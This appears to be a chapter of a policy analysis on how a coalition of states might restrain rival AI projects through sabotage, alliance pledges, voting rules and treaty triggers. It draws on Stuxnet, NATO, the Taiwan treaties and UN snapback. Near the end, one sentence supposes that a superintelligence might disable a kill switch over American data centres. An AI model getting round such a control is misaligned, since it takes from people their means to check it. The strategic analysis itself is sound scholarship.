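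The political scientist Jon Lindsay first studied Stuxnet as an example of cyberwarfare, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). A chapter of his book *Age of deception* (2025) reinterprets it as "secret diplomacy". Healey's review of the book, *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (2026), is generally critical but finds this part convincing. If Lindsay is right, whether Israel held off on an open attack matters more than how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke.

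Israel did wait, but Stuxnet may not have been the reason. Netanyahu and Barak were considering a strike in 2010, during the sabotage, and were still threatening one in 2012. The sabotage probably helped Israelis who opposed an attack. When Meir Dagan left Mossad in January 2011, he said that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015, which made waiting look safer.

Washington didn't rely on the worm alone. According to The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, the documentary *Zero Days* described Nitro Zeus, a far larger American plan to bring Iran to a halt by cyberattack. The Americans began it because they feared that Israel might attack, so they were preparing to be drawn into a war they were also trying to prevent.

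### How much time Stuxnet bought

Most accounts agree that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, but they differ on when and out of how many. Sanger puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 spinning in the summer of 2010. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) dates it to late 2009 or early 2010. The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors had counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 by February. The earlier date is probably more reliable because it is based on inspectors' counts. But this type of centrifuge often broke on its own, so Stuxnet may not have destroyed all of them.

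Estimates of the delay differ more. The Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had recovered, and that by 2012 Iran had enough uranium for five or more bombs if enriched further. Vićić and colleagues put the interruption at less than a year. A later report from Albright's institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the accumulation of low-enriched uranium.

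That report also gave a reason to take the loss seriously. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had installed 9,000, and had lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage and perhaps another 1,000 to Stuxnet. An analyst who counted spare parts could therefore see lasting damage, but a hawkish ally would probably look at the amount of enriched uranium and see almost none.

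### The escape

In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the worm spread from Natanz to computers around the world. Obama's briefers told him they thought the Israelis had modified the code, but didn't know whether Americans had been involved. Vice President Biden angrily blamed Israel, saying, "They went too far." Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had made the error.

Bringing Israel into the operation reassured it but also gave it the means to change the weapon. Only two governments took part, and afterwards the other one could not say for certain what Israel had done. Members of a larger coalition would have more trouble knowing what each of them had done.

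Iran at first denied that the worm had reached its enrichment plants, then said it had contained the worm. In 2011 it announced a military cyber unit, but in June 2012 Sanger wrote that there was little evidence Iran had begun to strike back. In August 2012, attackers widely believed to be Iranian wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) gives the number as more than 35,000. Attacks on American banks followed in September.

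The timing suggests that publicity made retaliation more likely, but Iran had already known about the worm for two years, and Western sanctions had become much harsher by 2012. Aanonsen notes that people have explained the bank attacks as retaliation either for the worm or for the sanctions. The Aramco attack should worry partners most because, in Sanger's account, Saudi Arabia took no part in the sabotage. If the attack was retaliation, a partner suffered for an operation it had not joined. But Saudi Arabia was also Iran's rival, and Iran may have wanted to hurt it anyway.

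### Israeli attacks without American agreement

Bombs and gunmen killed several Iranian nuclear scientists from 2010 onwards, and most experts attribute the killings to Israel. In January 2012, a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, categorically denied any American involvement, but Iran said it had evidence that the CIA was responsible. If Clinton was telling the truth, it did the United States little good, because Iran knew that the United States and Israel worked together and could not verify her denial.

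Relations between the United States and Israel were worse in April 2021, when an attack cut the power at Natanz while American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Vienna. According to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, suddenly losing both main and backup power would have destroyed some centrifuges, because operators have to slow them gradually. The White House said it had played no part. Israel reportedly gave Washington less than two hours' notice, which was too little time to object.

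Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the attack would strengthen Iran's position in the talks and that it could now fill Natanz with more advanced centrifuges. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than ever. Some critics think Israeli operations damaged American diplomacy as well as Iranian machines (e.g. Martorell Junyent, 2023, *How Israel Sabotaged U.S. Nuclear Diplomacy with Iran*).

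The United States and Israel each hid a policy that the other would have tried to stop. Vićić and colleagues quote a report that some of Obama's officials had kept their earlier talks with Iran secret because they thought they couldn't trust Netanyahu.

### Why a target might let sabotage pass

A government that publicly accuses an attacker may then have to respond, so it sometimes prefers to say nothing. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals may even help keep each other's secrets to limit a war. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. American officials knew, but kept quiet because the public might have demanded war with the Soviet Union.

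Cyberattacks may offer a similar way out. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) usually side with those who think cyberattacks make crises worse, but they accept that a cyberattack can relieve pressure on a government that feels it must do something and would otherwise use force. In 2019, for example, President Trump rejected air strikes on Iran, and American hackers attacked Iranian missile-control systems the same day. But when war already seems near, a surprise cyberattack might look like the start of it.

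Researchers writing in The Washington Post described 277 war games in which players were reluctant to escalate with cyberattacks and preferred proportionate responses. The games are only weak evidence about a dispute over superintelligence, because some players were students and none faced the permanent loss of their country's independence. Aanonsen doubts that cyberattacks are naturally a substitute for force, and argues that scholars and officials based much of this idea on Stuxnet, a single unusual case.

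Lindsay concluded in a 2013 article that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact, that is, when an open attack would bring unacceptable retaliation. This suggests that sabotage would tempt the United States and China more than it tempted Israel, which could hope to survive Iran's response to an air raid.

### Could a developer tell sabotage from failure?

For years, Iran's engineers didn't know they were under attack. Their instruments showed normal readings while centrifuges broke. Managers shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for the cause, and fired people. One participant told Sanger that the plan was to make the Iranians feel stupid.

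Vićić and colleagues model this. A target can see how well its project seems to be going but not whether anyone is sabotaging it, and it gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify the sanctions. Suppose success is worth 100 and the harm from sanctions is 30 (invented numbers), so the target should quit if its chance of success is below 30%. In this example, sabotage makes the chance look half as large as it is.

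If the target sees only a 20% chance that it faces a saboteur, it makes a small allowance for sabotage and quits when its results suggest less than a 25% chance of success. Because sabotage has halved the apparent chance, it abandons projects whose real chance is as high as 50%. If it is 90% sure that it faces a saboteur, it persists until its results suggest less than about 16%, which is a real chance of about 32%. The sabotage then discourages it barely more than sanctions alone would. But the saboteur can't easily stop, because a target that keeps allowing for sabotage after it ends will be overconfident.

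Iran became harder to fool. It accused Israel after a fire at Natanz in 2020, and Israel's defence minister replied, "Not every event that happens in Iran is necessarily related to us." Vićić and colleagues think Stuxnet helped bring Iran to negotiate, though they admit nobody can know what would have happened without it. Harsher sanctions and the election of a more conciliatory Iranian president in 2013 explain the talks at least as well.

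An AI developer would be quick to suspect sabotage, because strategists have publicly recommended it against projects like its own. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. But they report that AI performance rises quite regularly with computing power. A developer whose expensive new model fell far short of its forecast would have good reason to investigate, and could do so by repeating part of the work.

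A developer might also see sabotage where there was none. Suppose that a large run fails one time in five from ordinary problems and four times in five when sabotaged. A developer that thought there was a 10% chance of sabotage should raise its estimate to about 31% after a failure. If a coalition's threats had led it to start at 50%, it should raise its estimate to 80%. If it then treated every such failure as sabotage, it would be wrong about one in five and would blame the coalition for an accident.

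Sabotage could also lead a developer to deploy a faulty model without noticing the damage, which would be worse than a broken machine. Partners who joined the coalition because they feared losing control of AI would then have helped make an AI system less reliable.

### Partners who were never told

A rival could suspect the coalition of an attack without tracing it. The members would have shown which governments want the rival's project to fail when they announced a limit and threatened anyone who exceeded it. If a distant partner truthfully said it knew nothing about the attack, the rival could reasonably doubt it, because the partner would say the same thing if it had known.

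A partner might still prefer not to know about an operation, since its officials could then deny involvement without lying and would have nothing to leak. But a partner that wasn't told couldn't object to the operation or protect its companies before the retaliation. Aramco might have protected itself if it had been warned. Host states probably have more to gain from notice, while a distant partner may be better off not knowing.

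### Secrecy against deterrence

A threat deters only those who know about it. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they also value attacks that leave few signs. A coalition could have both if its rivals knew it could sabotage them but never knew which failures it had caused. In the Vićić model, though, hidden sabotage stops discouraging rivals once they know the coalition is capable of it. The coalition would therefore have to choose between deterring a rival from starting a project and secretly convincing it that the project doesn't work.

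Sabotage can also take too long. Planning for Stuxnet began in 2006 and centrifuges were failing by 2008, which was fast enough for a nuclear programme. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to worsen the other two. A coalition that had to stop an AI project within months might therefore release something it could not contain. Jason Healey replied that cyberattacks have looked weak partly because states have not yet used them when the stakes were higher. The stakes would surely be higher in a contest over superintelligence.

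AI may also make such attacks quicker to prepare. Healey reports that the average gap between the first report of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. Lindsay expects defenders to benefit from technology as much as attackers do. Healey thinks attackers are benefiting first, though defenders may eventually catch up.

The delay from sabotage is useful only if governments act on it. In Sanger's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison speculates that if the 2015 nuclear deal had failed, sanctions would have collapsed and Israel would have renewed its threat to attack. A patron that slows a rival's AI project without starting talks may face the same demand from its ally a year later.

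By then, the project may be harder to reach. Iran spent more on cybersecurity after Stuxnet, and after the 2025 bombing it moved facilities further underground. An AI developer that discovered sabotage could isolate its computers, screen its staff and move the work to a site its enemies hadn't found. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of it could cause alarm, but a government that had just lost a training run would have little reason to keep such an agreement. The new defences could also create another zone of immunity and tempt a hawkish member into the open attack that the sabotage was supposed to prevent.

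## Pledges that protect a partner without emboldening it

A government within range of retaliation will want a promise of help before it lends a coalition its airfields. The rival will consider how firm that promise is when deciding whether to retaliate, and so will the hawkish member when deciding whether to strike.

A firm promise can create moral hazard, just as full insurance can give a driver less reason to be careful. Benson argues in *Constructing International Security* that moral hazard explains much of the variety in how governments word their pledges.

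Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of harm to a member without its partners' help and 40 units with it (invented numbers). If the partners have promised help whatever happens, the member gains from any strike it values at more than 40. If it expects no help after striking alone, it gains only from a strike it values at more than 100. The wording of the pledge therefore matters for members that value the strike at between 40 and 100. A member that fears for its survival may value the strike far more than that, and no wording would deter it.

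A weaker promise of support restrains a hawkish coalition member but also makes it safer for the rival to retaliate. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue in *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* that some emboldening is useful, because an aggressor may leave a country alone if an ally's backing has made that country more willing to fight. This is less reassuring when the partner may strike first than when it would fight only if attacked.

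### How past pledges have worked

*Unpacking Alliances* (Benson, 2011) sorted 319 commitments made between 1816 and 2000. Some were deterrent, meant to stop an adversary from doing something, and others were compellent, meant to force it to do something.

| Type of pledge | When allies owe help | Link with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional deterrent | If an outsider attacks | Attacks on the holder 18% less likely |
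| Unconditional deterrent | If an ally feels threatened, even if it strikes first | Attacks on the holder 25% more likely |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Perhaps, because the treaty leaves room to refuse | No clear effect |
| Conditional compellent | If the target refuses a stated demand | No clear effect |
| Unconditional compellent | In any war, whoever starts it | Holder 249% more likely to start a dispute |

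The 18% reduction is small in absolute terms, since the chance of one country starting a dispute with another in a given year falls from 0.63% to 0.52%. Conditional pledges did more for weak countries backed by a great power, which were 39% less likely to suffer a violent attack. Many host states would be in that position.

These are correlations, and governments may sign their firmest pledges when they already expect war. A week before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, for example, Britain promised to help Poland even against an indirect threat.

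Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, tested whether pledges embolden the states that receive them. States that wanted to change the status quo and held an unconditional pledge started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69%), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 cases (49%) without such a pledge. But once the researchers controlled for other factors, the predicted chance rose only from 32.1% with no alliance to 32.5%. They call the effect dramatic, but such a small increase doesn't seem to support that. States satisfied with the status quo that held unconditional pledges started disputes in only 21 of 10,294 cases. Which members a coalition chooses may therefore matter more than how it words its pledges.

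A restraint coalition would also be practising both deterrence, when it warns a rival not to exceed a limit, and compellence, when it orders the rival to shut down a training run. For compellence, Benson's results favour a specific demand that the target can meet. In 1832, Britain and France told the Netherlands to withdraw its troops from Belgian territory or face an embargo and a French army. The Dutch refused, and the French drove them out of Antwerp. France could use force against the Netherlands at little risk, but a coalition making demands of China could not enforce them so safely.

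### Keeping both sides guessing

*The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) models a defender's choice between backing an ally firmly and leaving everyone unsure whether it will. A challenger can make a demand of the ally, called the protégé, which can give in or hold firm. If the protégé holds firm, the defender either supports it or stands aside. If the defender supports it, the challenger must back down or fight. If the defender stands aside, the protégé has to give in and may also leave the alliance.

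The defender would rather let its protégé lose the dispute (worth 2) than fight (worth 1), but it would rather fight than lose the protégé as an ally (worth 0). Let p be the chance that an abandoned protégé would leave. Against a challenger that is willing to fight, support is worth 1 and standing aside is worth 2(1 − p), so the defender should give support if p is above one half. In that case, the challenger can work this out too and makes no demand.

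If p is lower, the defender does best with what Zagare and Kilgour call a straddle, supporting its protégé only some of the time. When p is just below one half, the defender gives support half the time, which is enough to deter a challenger that would back down in a confrontation and still gives a loyal protégé some reason to concede. But a straddle never deters a challenger that prefers war to backing down.

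Zagare and Kilgour use their model to defend Sir Edward Grey's vagueness in 1914. They argue that he could not have credibly promised early on to fight for France, because the cabinet was divided and the public wanted to stay neutral until Germany invaded Belgium. Germany had backed down over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, when British policy was much the same, but they argue that it preferred war in 1914. They infer this preference mainly from Germany's decision to ignore the British ultimatum and fight, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it.

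If they are right, a vague pledge would work worst against the most dangerous rival, one that thinks superintelligence is close and would rather fight than stop.

Benson doubts that the protégé's threat to leave explains most vague pledges. Taiwan had no other protector available in the 1950s and has none today, yet the United States has been vague with it in both periods. In Benson's account, a pledge can be genuinely uncertain if the decision belongs to someone whose answer nobody can predict, such as a legislature. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to such pledges in 1960, arguing that any loophole the adversary can see weakens the threat.

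### What real treaties leave open

Article 5 of the NATO treaty requires allies to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force", which could be very little. *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case, 2026) therefore overstates the pledge when it describes it as an automatic guarantee. The article makes no exception for an ally that provoked the attack. The Soviet Union never tested the pledge by invading an ally, and the allies first invoked it on behalf of their strongest member, the United States, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of its credibility comes from the joint command and the American troops in Europe.

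American treaties with the Philippines, South Korea and Japan commit each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". This phrase lets Washington decide what to do and gives Congress a chance to refuse. Benson reads it as a promise to maybe intervene. The Philippines pressed for more precise wording in 1951. Leppo shows why a weak ally would want that, using an experiment in which American students expected a country's reputation to suffer more if it broke a precise agreement.

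The U.S. Senate (1954) ratified South Korea's treaty with an extra safeguard, an "understanding" that limited American help to cases of external attack on territory that Washington recognised as lawfully under South Korean control. The United States would therefore have no obligation to help if Syngman Rhee invaded the North. He never did, though probably more because his army was under American command than because of the understanding.

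The 1954 treaty with Taiwan covered the main island, the Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement", according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute. It left out the small islands that Chiang Kai-shek held just off the mainland. Skirmishes there were frequent, and it was hard to tell who had started them, so a firm pledge to defend these islands would have let Chiang provoke a war.

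Taiwan's promise not to use force without American agreement was put in separate notes because its foreign minister objected to including it in the treaty. An American negotiator told him the treaty had no chance of ratification without the promise, according to the U.S. State Department. The notes also barred Taiwan from moving military equipment to the offshore islands without American consent, according to John Foster Dulles's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*. Eisenhower sent the text of the notes to the U.S. Senate with the treaty, although Benson describes them as secret.

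Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* recounts that in January 1955 Dulles chose not to name the offshore islands that the United States would defend, so as "not to nail the flag to the mast." Congress let the president use force wherever he chose in the area. Chiang never invaded the mainland and Communist China never invaded Taiwan, but they fought over the islands that the pledge had left uncertain. Chiang's forces evacuated one group in 1955 with American help, and China shelled Quemoy again in 1958. The islands were much easier to reach than Taiwan, so the pledge's vagueness may not be why the fighting happened there.

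Vagueness can also draw a patron into a crisis. Rapp-Hooper (2015), in *Absolute Alliances*, argues that a patron may feel it has to intervene to clarify an ambiguous commitment, and uses the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis as a case. Dulles eventually spoke plainly to both sides. That October, The Harvard Crimson reported him saying that the United States would not "attack or tolerate attacks against the Chinese Communists" in the strait.

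The treaty ended in 1980, a year after the United States recognised the government in Beijing, without either party breaking it. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 replaced it with a commitment to supply defensive arms and a statement that an attack would be of grave concern, leaving the response to the president and Congress. This policy of strategic ambiguity is meant to deter China from attacking without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. China has not attacked and Taiwan has not declared independence, although Benson accepts that the peace could have other causes.

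Ukraine got much less from the Budapest Memorandum of 1994. It received security assurances in return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but the signatories promised little more than consultation if someone attacked it. Russia, one of the signatories, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

### An illustrative clause

A restraint coalition could try to combine a firm promise with a clear exception:

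> If a rival attacks a member for an action the coalition authorised, the other members will help defend that member. They owe no help to a member that struck without authorisation.

Suppose a hawkish member is considering bombing a rival's data centre without authorisation, and the rival would respond with missiles. The clause deters the member if it values the strike at 70 units, since it would now expect to lose 100, but not if it values the strike at 150. The clause may also fail if the other members can't do without the attacker's chip factories, because the attacker would expect them to rescue it whatever the treaty said.

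The clause works less well when nobody admits to an attack. Suppose a rival's training run collapses, and the rival blames one member and destroys a power station there. The member denies involvement, as it would have strong reason to do even if it were guilty. If it is innocent, the clause doesn't cover it, because there was no authorised action.

A later chapter of *Constructing International Security* (2012) predicts that states will avoid conditional pledges when they can't observe who did what, and will use probabilistic or unconditional ones instead. The Triple Alliance of 1882 shows the problem with conditional pledges. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy promised each other help against unprovoked attacks, but Italy stayed out of the war in 1914, arguing that Austria-Hungary had started it.

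The coalition could presume that a member under attack is innocent until an investigation finds otherwise. This would protect innocent members but bring back some of the moral hazard. If a secret attacker sees a 60% chance that its partners will help, its expected loss from retaliation is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100, or 64. The member that valued a strike at 70 would now go ahead if it could strike secretly.

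The clause works worst when retaliation hits an innocent host. If the hawkish member strikes alone and the rival bombs a base that member uses in another member's territory, nobody has to help the host, because the strike was not authorised. Few governments would offer bases on those terms.

A better version would add two sentences:

> Members will help protect the territory of a host that did not join or knowingly allow an unauthorised strike. Until an investigation is complete, they will presume that a member under attack did not strike on its own initiative, and will give it only defensive help.

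Partners could pledge only defensive help to the host, meaning interceptors, launch warnings and repairs, but no attacks on the rival. This would let them protect the host without joining the hawkish member's war, although Benson warns that a powerful ally may find it hard to limit its help once it is fighting. A host could also file a confidential refusal with the coalition before a strike, so that it could later prove it had not consented. The rival would not see that refusal, so it might bomb the host anyway.

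### Guarantees against the leading power

No clause can make the strongest member keep its word, but partners can ask for protection that doesn't depend on a new decision in Washington, such as interceptors they own and keep on their territory, or American troops whose deaths would be hard to ignore. They can ask for a treaty rather than an executive agreement, which governments can drop more easily. They can also ask to see American plans. Rapp-Hooper describes NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the American talks with Japan on deterrence as ways for a patron to calm its allies' fear of abandonment by telling them more.

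AI adds the fear that the United States will stop needing its allies. With superintelligence, the United States might be strong enough to break the deal Forethought recommends, in which allies trade chips for access to the best American models. Forethought's mildest remedy is for allies to host data centres for American AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access. Its most drastic one, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies a kill switch over American data centres, to use if Washington cut them off. A related idea is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Forethought sees this as something to demand at a late stage, once governments understand what AGI means for their security.

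If the United States would gain 30 units by cutting off its allies and lose 100 if they destroyed its data centres, the switch protects the allies only while Washington sees more than a 30% chance that they would use it. That chance might be low, because destroying the data centres would not restore the allies' access and could start a war with a country they had depended on for protection. The chance might also fall as American AI improved, because a superintelligence might find a way to disable the switch.

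A kill switch would give a hawkish ally a way to attack an AI project without needing aircraft or anyone's permission, and China might steal the means to use it. Requiring several governments to activate the switch together would reduce both dangers, but Washington could then block its use more easily by winning over one of them.

A kill switch for American data centres would do little to protect allies from abandonment in war. They could threaten to use it if the United States failed to defend them from Chinese retaliation, but carrying out that threat under Chinese missile fire would mean destroying the data centres of the only country that might still help them.

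## Voting rules, vetoes and automatic triggers

A partner that promises help only after an authorised strike needs to know who can authorise one. Members of a restraint coalition could let each government decide for itself, take a majority vote, or require everyone's consent. They could also adopt an automatic trigger, which sets off a response once a stated condition is met, without a new decision.

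| Rule | Fear of entrapment | Fear of abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may act | Highest, because nobody can stop a hawkish member | Remains, because partners that never agreed can refuse to help |
| Majority | Falls on the members that lose the vote | Lower, though the losers may help half-heartedly |
| Unanimity | Lowest on paper, but a frustrated member may act anyway | Highest, because one refusal can leave a threatened member alone |
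| Automatic trigger | Members may have to join a response they no longer want | Lowest on paper, if members do what they promised |

MAIM amounts to the any-member rule, since one alarmed rival is enough to trigger sabotage, although no treaty would establish it. The joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest could follow any of these rules, depending on how many governments had to press the switch. A vote would do little to slow preparations for sabotage because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, cyber commands already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology as part of their job.

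### Seven members and one alarm

Suppose seven members each examine signs that a rival is close to superintelligence and vote independently on whether to attack. Each votes to attack with probability 0.9 if the threat is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The last column below assumes that one alarm in ten is real.

| Votes needed | Chance of action if the threat is real | Chance of action if it is not | Share of attacks that hit a harmless project |
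|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | Nearly 1 | 0.79 | 88% |
| Four of seven | 0.997 | 0.033 | 23% |
| Five of seven | 0.974 | 0.005 | 4% |
| All seven | 0.48 | 0.00001 | 0.02% |

Under the any-member rule, the coalition avoids a mistaken attack only if all seven governments correctly judge that there is no threat, which has a probability of 0.8⁷, or 0.21. Under unanimity, it stops a real threat only if all seven recognise it, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Majority voting stops real threats nearly as often as the any-member rule and leads to far fewer mistaken attacks.

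The any-member rule can still make sense to a government that is frightened enough of superintelligence. Let D be the loss from missing a real project and W the loss from attacking a harmless one. If one alarm in ten is real, letting any member act beats a majority vote only when D is at least about 2,500 times W. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that ratio, but W would also be enormous if the mistaken attack started a nuclear war. A majority vote beats unanimity at a much lower ratio, whenever D is more than about 0.6 times W.

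An automatic trigger is only as reliable as its indicator. If the indicator went off for 90% of real threats and 20% of harmless projects, the coalition would attack harmless projects six times as often as it would under majority vote. Members could choose a more reliable indicator, such as a confirmed training run above a stated size, but the rival could then keep its runs just below that size.

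### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem with letting any member act. Suppose several people all want what is best for the group, and any one of them can take an action that would affect everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful, one overestimate is enough to make it happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who overestimates. This can happen even when the estimates are right on average.

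In their model, the chance that at least one of N agents wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where V is the true value of the action and F(x) is the chance that an agent's error in estimating V is below x. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, this chance is about 16% with one agent, about 50% with four, and about 70% with seven.

Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse. When everyone has to agree, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, so the group passes up good actions too often. Bostrom and colleagues use the UN Security Council as an example. They accept that some vetoes there reflect national interests, but think others may reflect honest disagreement about what would do good.

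One remedy is for each member to raise its own standard of proof. A government that is alone in wanting to attack should ask why the six others don't. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act if the evidence points to any value above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it is a mistake to think the unilateralist's curse applies to all agents, however rational they are. That may be true, but a frightened cabinet could just as easily conclude that the other six are complacent rather than doubt its own judgment.

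Majority voting requires less of each government. It follows the median opinion, so one extreme estimate can't decide the result, and the losers can go on thinking they were right as long as they comply. Deciding who should vote is harder. If only members able to attack had a vote, the coalition would exclude host states that have no long-range weapons but would suffer the retaliation. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that voter would influence the others without being bound. But that rule would exclude the most hawkish members, which the vote is meant to restrain.

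The model also assumes that all members want the same thing. Even with an accurate estimate of the threat, a hawkish member beyond the range of retaliation might attack because it would gain while its partners suffered the consequences, so sharing information would not prevent this.

Sharing information also undermines the voting figures, which hold only if the seven governments make their mistakes independently. They won't if most rely on the same satellites and the same secret agent. In the extreme case, all seven follow a single report that points to a threat 90% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. They then all vote the same way, so every rule gives the same result. The chance of a mistaken attack rises to 20%, from 3.3% under a majority vote and from about one in 80,000 under unanimity.

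If a shared report decided everyone's vote only half the time, the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 12% under a majority vote and 10% under unanimity. Pooling evidence is still worthwhile because it improves everyone's judgment. But seven votes based on one source should count as roughly one opinion, and some members should assess the raw evidence before they hear what the hawkish member thinks.

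### NATO's consensus over Kosovo

NATO's council decides by consensus, without voting. A proposal passes if no member objects, often by a set deadline. The alliance had 19 members in March 1999, when it began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. If each member had independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of all 19 agreeing would have been about 14%.

NATO's members agreed to the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, partly because agreeing did not oblige any of them to fight. Most Greeks opposed the bombing, but their government let it go ahead and kept its own aircraft out of it. In January, NATO's council had also authorised the secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes, so reluctant governments didn't have to consent again just before the war.

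During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, the allies argued about what to bomb. The North Atlantic Council approved broad phases of the campaign, while a few governments, mainly those of the United States, Britain and France, reviewed sensitive targets. French President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. American commanders complained that the reviews slowed the campaign, which lasted 78 days.

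The United States avoided some of this by flying its stealth bombers under separate American orders. On 7 May, one of them bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said that the CIA had proposed the target and misidentified the building, but China did not accept this explanation. Crowds in Beijing then attacked both the American and British embassies, even though the aircraft was American and, by the American account, so was the mistake. A coalition with a careful system for approving targets could likewise suffer for an attack that bypassed it.

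Consensus rules can also delay help to an exposed ally. In February 2003, with a war in Iraq approaching, Turkey wanted NATO to plan for its defence. France, Germany and Belgium refused because they thought planning would imply that war was inevitable. After six days, the allies got round the French veto by moving the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and Turkey got its help. The same delay might have been too long for a country already under missile fire.

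### The disputed trigger in Resolution 1441

Governments sometimes reach unanimity by leaving unclear what would trigger enforcement. On 8 November 2002, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences". If inspectors reported that Iraq was obstructing them, the Council would meet to "consider the situation".

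France, Russia and China declared that the resolution ruled out any automatic use of force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that it had no hidden triggers. But he added that it didn't prevent any country from defending itself if the Council failed to act.

The governments disagreed about whether the Council had to decide anything at that meeting or only talk. France thought a war would need another resolution, while the United States thought a discussion was enough. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that getting another resolution would be the safest legal course. Three days later, Chirac said France would vote against one. Britain, the United States and Spain abandoned their draft on 17 March, and Goldsmith told Parliament that the existing resolutions were sufficient. The invasion began on 20 March.

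The United States thought it had never given France the veto that France believed it had kept. Because the wording was vague, they did not have this argument until American and British troops were in position around Iraq. Members of an AI coalition could easily have the same argument when they were already prepared to strike, if their treaty promised only "appropriate measures" against anyone who exceeded a computing limit.

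### Snapback against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a clearer trigger. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions but included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. If any participant in the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action, as they usually could.

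Snapback was in effect an any-member rule. Governments could accept it because the Council had agreed on the sanctions years earlier and could lift them again if the complaint turned out to be wrong, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed.

In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the UN Security Council's 15 members objected, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September, but most governments ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The rule was precise about what would follow a valid complaint, so the dispute was about who could make one.

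Britain, France and Germany were still in the Iran nuclear deal when they triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. They used the 30 days before sanctions would return to bargain, offering Iran a delay of up to six months if it let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran didn't do enough to satisfy the three countries. Two Security Council resolutions that would have stopped or delayed the sanctions got only four votes each, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China called their return legally void and refused to cooperate.

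The trigger therefore overcame their veto but didn't make them comply. An exposed member of an AI coalition could be let down in the same way if its partners agreed to automatic penalties and then didn't impose them.

Hardware might enforce a trigger better than governments would. As an option outside their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues mention AI chips with built-in locks, which would run only while several governments kept approving their licences. If a country left the agreement, the others could shut off its chips by withholding approval. This would not require missiles, but a government acting on a false alarm could shut down hospitals and banks that ran on the same chips.

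### MIRI's Executive Council and Article XII

MIRI's draft treaty sets different rules for different decisions. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, governs the coalition and must reach consensus before taking any new step. A technical body led by a director-general runs the monitoring.

| Decision | Who can block it | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
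|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run within the limits | Inspectors from either country | The run doesn't start |
| Keep an emergency change to the limits beyond 30 days | Either country | The change lapses |
| Inspect a suspected site | Either country | Nobody inspects it |
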